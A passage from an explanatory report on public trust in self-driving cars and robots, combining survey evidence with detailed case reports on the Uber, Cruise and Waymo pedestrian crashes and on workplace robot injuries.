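A year later, fear had fallen 5 points to 61 per cent, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The fall could be due to chance, because the 2025 survey of 888 adults had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book.

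AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a separate survey series with a consistent set of questions for licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. Their comfort with robotaxis and fully automated private cars declined, but their comfort with fully automated subways and trains increased, as did their trust in driver assistance. So these drivers had not turned against automation in general. Road crashes may have contributed to the declines, but a seven-year trend can't be attributed to any one crash.

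### People who have ridden and people who haven't

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43 per cent who would be "not at all" comfortable. People in other countries are uneasy too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy.

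Forty per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. A larger survey, of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found the same pattern with a looser definition of comfort. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that 72 per cent of riders and 21 per cent of non-riders would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone. They call experience the strongest predictor of comfort and write that it "strongly shapes attitudes".

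Having ridden in a robotaxi strongly predicts comfort with riding alone, but the figures could look the same even if riding had never changed anybody's mind. About 7 per cent of the adults in that survey had ridden, and about 25 per cent were comfortable with riding alone. Since 72 per cent of riders were comfortable, about 20 per cent of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of everyone else. The whole gap would appear if people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely as others to try a robotaxi. That is plausible, because people who are afraid of driverless cars have good reason to avoid them.

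Riders also differ from other people in ways the ride did not cause. In the same survey, 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Men had ridden more than twice as often as women, and people with graduate degrees nearly six times as often as people with some college education. Young, educated and male respondents were more comfortable with the cars anyway. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but it is harder to adjust for an interest in new technology.

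The same problem affects AAA's claim that experience will ease drivers' fears. Its evidence in 2017 was that owners of cars with driver assistance were on average 75 per cent more likely to trust the technology than other drivers. But people who distrust automatic braking are presumably less likely to pay extra for it, so the owners may have trusted the technology before they bought it.

Riding may still have an effect. Most rides are uneventful, and in the betting experiment, successes did restore most people's confidence. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* describes a better test, in which researchers recorded people's opinions before their first ride in an autonomous vehicle and again after a successful one. Because this compares each person with their earlier self, differences between keen and reluctant people matter much less. Ideally,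 a second group would answer the same questions twice without riding, in case opinions were changing anyway. Successful rides also can't show how a frightening one would affect people's opinions.

Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders. In AAA's 2020 survey, 72 per cent said they would feel safer if they could do this, compared with only 47 per cent who said the same of rigorous testing and inspections. People were also more willing to use a forecasting algorithm when they could adjust it slightly, so the wish for control seems to go beyond cars.

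### Living among robotaxis in Los Angeles

People who never ride in robotaxis may still share the streets with them. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports a survey, conducted from February to May 2026, of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs robotaxis. Only 5 per cent had used one in the past year, and 9 per cent rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents or injuries, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey.

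Residents had a low opinion of road safety in general, so the 9 per cent is less damning than it sounds on its own. Only 12 per cent considered ride-hailing with a human driver safe from accidents, not significantly more, and only 27 per cent said so of private cars. Some may also have worried more about what other drivers would do around the robotaxi than about the robotaxi itself.

Robotaxis did much better on safety from harassment or crime: 23 per cent rated them safe, compared with 17 per cent for ride-hailing with a driver. Nearly all of that difference came from women, of whom 21 per cent rated robotaxis safe and 13 per cent rated ride-hailing with a driver safe. A woman might therefore expect a robotaxi to be less safe in traffic and still prefer it late at night. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" driverless cars would mix these judgements, although a collision should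 affect views of traffic safety much more than views of safety from harassment or crime.

The survey doesn't show that living near the cars makes people distrust them, because it had no matching group from a city without robotaxis, and the national surveys asked different questions.

### Cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of bystanders comes from Pittsburgh, where Uber began picking up passengers in test cars in September 2016, with a human driver ready to take over. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, asked people how safe they felt sharing the road with the cars. Its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) had 1,119 responses, and its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) had 795. Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle when the Uber car hit her, died between the two surveys.

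In 2019, about 60 per cent of respondents said her death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with autonomous vehicles, while 37 per cent said it had made their opinion worse and nearly 3 per cent said it had improved it. Yet respondents as a group felt slightly safer around the cars than respondents had in 2017. In both years, respondents felt safer around autonomous vehicles than around human drivers.

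One explanation is that uneventful encounters outweighed the news. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of respondents who had met one of the cars while cycling rose from 35 to 53 per cent, and the share who had met one on foot rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Many described these encounters with words like "unremarkable". But different people answered in the two years. In 2017, 29 per cent of responses came from a separate survey of BikePGH's donor-members, who were slightly more supportive of testing in the city than the public. In 2019, nearly half of respondents said they were members. A larger share of members could have made the average more favourable even if nobody had changed their mind.

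The written comments help explain how people could think worse of the testing and still feel safe on the street. Many respondents directed their anger at Uber. One said the crash had not affected their opinion of autonomous vehicles but had "DEFINITELY" affected their opinion of Uber's leadership, which they accused of blaming first Herzberg and then the driver. Others suspected the company of darkening the video to make Herzberg look harder to see. Uber also suspended its road tests after the crash, so most of the cars people met afterwards belonged to another company, Argo AI, and a cyclist could deeply distrust Uber without having a reason to feel less safe.

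People had been hurt in Pittsburgh as well. The timeline in BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles* records that in January 2018 a truck ran a red light and hit an Argo car, sending people to hospital. The Tribune-Review journalist Brambila describes a complaint that a cyclist broke an arm that summer after an Argo car passed too closely. A spokesman said Argo had not known about the incident until the week of her article on the release of the 2019 results. If the company hadn't heard of it, most respondents presumably hadn't either, so the second survey can't show how they would have reacted to a local injury blamed on the car itself.

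Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, analysed both rounds and found that people with more exposure to the cars felt safer around them. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues, in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, found that people who had encountered the cars expected more safety benefits from them. Bystanders have less choice about their exposure than passengers do, because a cyclist on the way to work encounters whatever is on the road. This makes the Pittsburgh link somewhat better evidence that exposure builds trust, but it is still weak because a nervous cyclist can take another street and an enthusiast is more likely to notice and remember the cars.

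Rahman and colleagues also found that people felt less safe if the Arizona crash had worsened their opinion. The crash may have frightened them, or people who already felt safe may have found it easier to dismiss as a fluke.

### How to isolate the effect of one injury

Nobody knows when the next injury will happen, so researchers would need to start surveying people before it does. They could ask a new random sample the same questions every week, in several cities with robotaxis and several without. When a robotaxi injured someone, they would compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. Political scientists call this an "unexpected event during survey" design. The two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, unless the news makes some people more willing to answer a survey.

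The samples would have to be larger than AAA's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in fear from 65 to 70 per cent, researchers would need simple random samples of about 1,400 people each before and after the injury. Panels that rely on heavy weighting would need more people. Interviewing the same people again would reduce the number needed and show who had changed their mind. Further interviews after one, six and twelve months could show whether trust returned.

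Surveying a comparison city helps separate the effect of an injury from the effects of other events at the same time. Suppose trust falls from 40 to 30 per cent in the city where the injury occurred, and from 40 to 36 per cent in a similar city with the same robotaxis. The 6-point difference between the two falls estimates the extra effect of the injury happening locally. The 4-point fall in the second city is harder to interpret, because people there will have seen the news too, so it may reflect the injury as well as other events. Asking about driverless trains and ordinary taxis would help show whether people had become more anxious about transport in general.

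Researchers could also find people who had not heard about a real crash, give a randomly chosen half of them an accurate news report about it, and measure everyone's trust that day and again some months later. This experiment would isolate the effect of the report without hurting or deceiving anyone. However, people who miss the news about a crash may care less about driverless cars than those who follow it.

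## Case reports: three road injuries and what followed

Most people surveyed after a crash know little about it beyond the headlines. Investigators can learn far more, because a self-driving car records what its sensors detected and how its software responded. They have examined three American crashes in detail. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in 2026. Uber has since sold its self-driving unit and General Motors has closed Cruise's robotaxi service, but Waymo still carries passengers.

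### Tempe, March 2018

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was coming towards her at about 44 miles an hour, just under the speed limit. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in those seconds. The table is a shortened version of the record in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

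| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
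| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. A few consecutive positions would have shown somebody walking steadily across the road. Without them, the software treated an unknown object as stationary, and soon predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

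The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking so that the car wouldn't brake violently at false alarms. The human operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car didn't warn her that the pause had begun. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

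Braking earlier could have saved her. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was about 160 feet away, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It could have stopped in about 140 feet, ignoring any lag in the brakes, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. Uber had accepted a greater risk of missing a real danger in return for fewer false alarms. In the research on nuclear plants, people forgave false alarms much more readily than missed dangers.

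The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its brakes active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

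That left the operator, whom Uber was paying to watch for rare failures, as the only backup, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and dozens of uneventful trips gave her good reason to expect another. Earlier that night, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a crash. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is close to what trust researchers call overtrust.

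Uber had made this lapse more likely. Less than five months earlier, it had cut its crews from two operators to one, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have affected. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but a reader who saw only the probable cause would blame the operator, the person nearest the machine, as people often did in the judgement experiments.

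Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and gave investigators comprehensive data. The public saw a dashboard video in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact. Some respondents to the Pittsburgh survey suspected Uber of darkening it. The NTSB thought the video didn't reliably show what the operator could have seen, because of the night-time conditions and the quality of the camera. Its investigators went to the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the video. So the video probably made the crash look harder to avoid than it was, even if nobody had altered it.

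Within days, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test, and fear of self-driving cars rose in AAA's next poll. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB advised states to require a plan for managing risk before they allow tests, and noted that Arizona had not set up such a process 20 months after the death.

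Uber kept the programme for almost three more years. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, with two operators in each car. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even if that could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber said the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. In December 2020 Uber sold the unit, which had been losing large sums, to Aurora, a competitor. The crash had delayed the unit's work and damaged its reputation, but Uber was also short of money because the pandemic had reduced demand for rides.

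### San Francisco, October 2023

The San Francisco crash had two parts, and the robotaxi's software was much more clearly at fault in the second. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, while the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' findings with a California regulator.

On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her, carried her forward and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi was approaching at about 18 miles an hour. She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It began braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and had barely slowed.

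The robotaxi could have missed her only if it had begun braking the moment she landed. Attentive drivers typically take between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan but had not accounted for a possible collision between them. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor.

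The robotaxi then stopped, with the woman underneath it. The software had located her incorrectly and registered a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision. This one was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her.

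A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never tracked them. The car stopped because her body was holding back one of the rear wheels, which the software registered as a fault in the car. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the first impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The woman survived with serious injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

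Cruise's first statement about the robotaxi's movements was an honest mistake. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and executives wanted to correct them. Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not know that it had then dragged her. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer working from the robotaxi's data told colleagues on an internal channel that it had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. Cruise's senior leaders discussed this at a meeting that began at 6:45.

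They decided to leave the public statement as it had been since midnight. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Although people at Cruise now knew that the "complete stop" line was false, staff kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, along with a video that left out the dragging.

More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators later that day. The regulators were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit. Notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Yet nobody from Cruise mentioned it to either agency. Cruise's staff tried to play a 45-second video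 that showed the dragging, over an internet connection that kept failing, and waited for questions about it, but the regulators asked none. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video without interruptions that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. The DMV did not receive its copy for ten days. Cruise chose not to answer when a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging. Forbes published the story on 6 October, attributing it to a local politician.

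Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Still, it had a good argument that a company planning to hide the dragging from one agency was unlikely to send the video to another on the first day. That argument is weaker for the written reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

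The engineer Dan Luu, who wrote a detailed summary of the law firm's report, thinks that most large technology companies would have been less open than Cruise was. If he is right, part of Cruise's mistake was to apply the software industry's habit of playing down faults to a machine that can kill people.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. It said in its order that it had learned of the second movement from another agency, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to evaluate the safety of the cars. Misreading the collision was a failure of ability, which engineers could correct. The omission was a failure of integrity, and it made the failure of ability harder to put right, because the DMV depends on a company's own account to know whether a correction works and now had reason to doubt Cruise's. In the experiment on nuclear plants, the same combination damaged trust the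 most.

The number of injuries alone would not have justified the suspension. Cruise described the woman as the first pedestrian hurt in more than five million miles of driving. With the invented injury rates used earlier for a sound and a flawed fleet, one injury over that distance would lower the probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the details of the crash showed that any robotaxi with the same software might drive on with somebody underneath it, so the DMV had a reason to stop the fleet even if Cruise had been completely open. Cruise's own engineers had raised the question of grounding the fleet the day after the crash, but the chief executive and the chief operating officer thought there was too little evidence to justify it.

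Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. The financial penalties were small for a company owned by GM. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in the November agreement with prosecutors it accepted a $500,000 fine.

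In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise had not carried passengers without a driver since the autumn of 2023, while Waymo had been expanding. The omission therefore seems to have led to the suspension, then to a lost year, and finally to the closure. The link between the lost year and the closure is the least certain, because Cruise had been expensive from the start and GM might have given up on it anyway.

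### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and drove away empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its front right headlight, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services, and the car stayed nearby until the police came.

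Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and published its own account five days later. It said that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and that the car slowed to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reported Waymo's calculation that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6, so if Waymo is right, its software may have spared the girl a much worse injury. Both speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give a speed at impact.

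Waymo's comparison also starts when the girl appeared, so it doesn't settle whether the car should already have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation will consider whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. A careful driver might have slowed to 10 miles an hour beside a queue of parents' cars because children were likely to get out of them. In the judgement experiment with the stopped bus, people expected that sort of foresight only from a human driver.

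The girl had also almost got across. She came from the robotaxi's left, and the right side of its front hit her, so a car arriving a moment later might have missed her.

Whether the robotaxi broke the speed limit is less clear. The collision happened in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, the local journalist Damien Newton argues that a car doing 17 there had probably been over the limit moments before. It may have been, but it had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. Gaining two miles an hour in a little over a second takes only gentle acceleration. Newton also writes that the NTSB found no reckless driving, but the agency's preliminary report makes no judgement on whether the driving was reckless.

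Local reaction was divided. California Teamsters leaders called for an indefinite suspension of Waymo's permit and said that robotaxis were "terrorizing our kids". The union also objects to robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs. A parent speaking for Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets said that distracted and speeding human drivers were the more persistent danger to children and that more Waymo cars would help. Both statements appear in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

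Waymo's earlier record gave its critics stronger grounds for complaint than this crash did. Federal records showed one previous contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. In November 2025 a car in Arizona had stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until rescuers lifted it. Waymo said he had tried to get out before the car fully stopped. School officials in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another Waymo car doing so on 12 January while pupils were boarding.

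Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo had not been very open with its data in recent months. He was referring to a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco. But he thought that the Santa Monica collision would have been much worse at a higher speed, and that Waymo was not entirely to blame for every incident with a school bus.

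Neither federal agency appears to have published a conclusion about Santa Monica by early December 2026. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe report, and at that pace its final report on Santa Monica would appear in about September 2027. Waymo has kept operating, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 of its vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved their problem with school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

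### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the three crashes on the points that might explain what happened to each company.

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death | Serious injuries | Minor injuries |
| What the car did wrong | Detected her but did not brake in time | Drove on with her underneath | Undecided; may have been too fast for the setting |
| What people did | Operator watched a programme; pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk | Nissan driver hit her first and fled; pedestrian crossed against the signal | Child ran out between stopped vehicles |
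| Disclosure | Full data to investigators | Dragging left out of meetings, press statements and early reports | Reported the same day; public account after five days |
| Prior record | 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, mostly other vehicles hitting Uber's | No pedestrian injuries in over five million miles, by Cruise's count | An earlier contact with a child; repeated illegal passing of school buses |
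| What followed | Tests resumed after nine months; unit sold in 2020 | Permit suspended after 22 days; service closed in 2024 | Service continues |

The severity of the injuries can't fully explain the different outcomes. Uber was testing on public roads again nine months after killing somebody, while Cruise never resumed driverless rides after an injury the victim survived. Severity may well explain why so little happened to Waymo, since few regulators would close a service over a collision that left a child with minor injuries.

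Who caused the accident also does little to explain what followed. Cruise's executives were right that a human driver caused the first collision in San Francisco, but they focused on this so much that they neglected what their own car did next. A spotless record also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Waymo had more known problems with children and school buses than Cruise had with pedestrians, though it had also driven many more miles.

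Disclosure is a better explanation, at least for the suspension of Cruise's permit, because the DMV cited the omission as a reason in its order. It can't explain why Uber gave up its programme, since Uber did give investigators its data. Waymo's case doesn't show that openness protects a company either. Its car had braked quickly and the child had walked away, so Waymo had good reason to be open, and it is hard to separate the effect of its openness from the effect of a mild accident.

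Both programmes could have ended for financial reasons. Uber and GM each had another business to protect and were spending heavily on self-driving cars that earned them little. Either company might have stopped even if no one had been injured. The injuries may only have made it easier for executives who already had doubts to end the funding.

The three cases differ in at least six ways, so several explanations fit equally well. The crashes also happened years apart, in two states, at companies of very different sizes. The most useful comparison would be a company whose car seriously hurt someone through an obvious fault and that told regulators everything that day, but none of the three cases fits that description. If Cruise had told regulators everything that day, the DMV might have stopped the cars for a few weeks while engineers fixed the software, or it might have suspended the permit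 anyway.

A company may already have hidden the details of a minor injury and kept its permit. If it hid them well enough, no investigator would have written a report about the case.

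## Case reports: injuries from robots at work

Robots also injure people in factories and warehouses, where few outsiders see the accident and a short database entry may be its only public record. Deaths are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 in 26 years of the national census of fatal work injuries. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The counts may differ because the census has no code for robots, so researchers have to search the descriptions for words like "robot" and decide which machines count as robots.

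Lesser injuries are much more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims in that state alone, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports 77 accidents found in the severe injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator.

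| | US deaths, 1992–2017 | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Fixed robot | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Mobile robot | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| Description mentions maintenance | 59% | – | – |
| Cage or other enclosure | Mentioned in 24% | – | Caged 14%, uncaged 31%, unknown 55% |

Fixed robots, mostly arms bolted in place, cause most of the harm. In the severe injury reports, they mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

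None of these studies counted how many victims were inside a guarded area. A description can mention a cage without saying whether the victim was inside it, or leave out a cage that was there. Among the Ohio claims where reviewers could tell whether the robot was caged, about three in ten involved a caged robot.

A fence keeps production workers away from a robot, but whoever repairs the robot has to go inside the fence. Of the 17 maintenance deaths where the record gave the task, 12 happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The standard precaution is lockout, which means cutting the power and fitting a lock so that nobody can restart the machine. Maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the descriptions from the first half of the period and 73 per cent of those from the second. The increase may not be real, because the census began allowing much longer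 descriptions in 2011.

Robots have probably become safer per machine. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first half of the study period and 22 in the second, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew about eightfold. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped. But neither study could count the hours people spent near robots. A fifth of the Ohio claims were for strains and similar injuries, often from lifting parts, so a "robot-related" claim doesn't always mean that a robot hit somebody.

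### Ionia, Michigan, July 2015

Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, had worked at a car-parts factory in Ionia for 12 years when she died. Her death is unusually well documented because her husband sued the companies behind the assembly line. The fullest account is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan.

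The line made trailer hitches in six enclosed zones, separated by movable walls. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, sealing it off from the zones still running. The technician then put a lock on the open door.

On 7 July a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a hitch. The hitch was crooked, and the robot got stuck stretched across the wall. Holbrook went into zone 150, where both sides in the lawsuit agreed she would have seen the problem. To free the robot she had to stand in zone 140 with its control panel. The safe route was to go back out, walk round to the door of zone 140 and shut that zone down too. Instead, she climbed over the wall. The wall would normally have risen when she shut down zone 150, but the stuck robot was holding it down.

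Zone 140 still had power, and the wall between it and zone 130 was still low. Sensors in zone 140 checked whether the fixtures that held the hitches were empty, but a fixture could register as empty if its hitch moved just four millimetres. This apparently happened after Holbrook moved the stuck robot. A robot from zone 130 swung in with another hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

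Within hours, the line had new programming that shut down all the zones involved whenever anyone opened a single door. State inspectors said that a lockout device could have halted the machine, and regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. Holbrook's husband argued that the line should always have shut down as it did after her death. The judge dismissed his negligence claim because Michigan's product liability law covered the programming, but let product liability claims against Prodomax, which built the line, continue even though Holbrook had not followed the procedure.

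The court said that she skipped the procedure "for unknown reasons", so it is unclear whether this was overtrust. She may have thought zone 140 had stopped. She may have known it was running and counted on the robots to stay away from a full fixture, which would be overtrust in the strict sense. Or she may have wanted to save a walk and not thought about the robots in zone 130. The speed of the repair suggests that the design deserved a good share of the blame, although stopping the whole line for every jam reduces production.

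### Goseong, South Korea, November 2023

The man who died in Goseong also had to work within a robot's reach. He was in his forties and worked for a company that installs robots. On the evening of 7 November he was checking a robot's sensor at a pepper-sorting plant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The robot gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reports that problems with the sensor had already delayed the test.

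A police investigator quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* described the robot as a machine that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". Such a machine may have no means of recognising a person, so headlines about it confusing the worker with a box of vegetables made it sound cleverer than it was.

In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim reports that police investigated whether the robot was defective or badly designed, but early evidence pointed more towards human error. Both explanations could be true. If a robot can start gripping while a technician is testing its sensor, the design is poor even if the technician also broke a rule. The plant's owner called for a "precise and safe" system. Kim also reports public concern that such robots give people working nearby a false sense of security.

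### A chess match in Moscow

Officials also pointed to the victim's mistake after an injury in public, although this victim was seven years old. In July 2022 a boy was playing chess against a robot arm at a tournament in Moscow. He reached for the board before the arm had finished its turn, and the arm broke his finger by clamping it against the board. Video shows several adults rushing to free him.

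Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to answer. Sergey Smagin of the Russian Chess Federation called the robot "absolutely safe" and said that children needed to be warned. But the robot was safe only if a child waited his turn. A gripper too weak to break a finger, or a sensor that stopped the arm when a hand came over the board, would have protected the boy even if he hurried.

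The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast, while volunteers wrote down his moves. This shows that he still wanted to play chess, but not whether he would have played the robot again.

### Test drivers and sudden braking

Robotaxis have injured some of the test drivers who supervise them without crashing. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published a review of injury data that employers had reported to OSHA. It found at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025 (Richman, 2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*). Most came from sudden braking or swerving, and the injuries included whiplash and sprains. In one case, a fast-turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

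BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that eleven of the injuries came from Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. BGR mentions a driver in Phoenix who missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason. Richman mentions a driver who missed 175 days after a Waymo braked for children in its path. These may be two drivers, or one whose accident the two articles explain differently. The cause matters because the car should brake hard for a child, so the braking was a fault only if there was nothing to brake for.

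In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles, four days apart. Zoox told regulators that in the first case the software had braked too hard for a cyclist in the next lane. According to NHTSA, Zoox had updated the software by November 2024 and filed a recall over the unnecessary braking in March 2025. Yet Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

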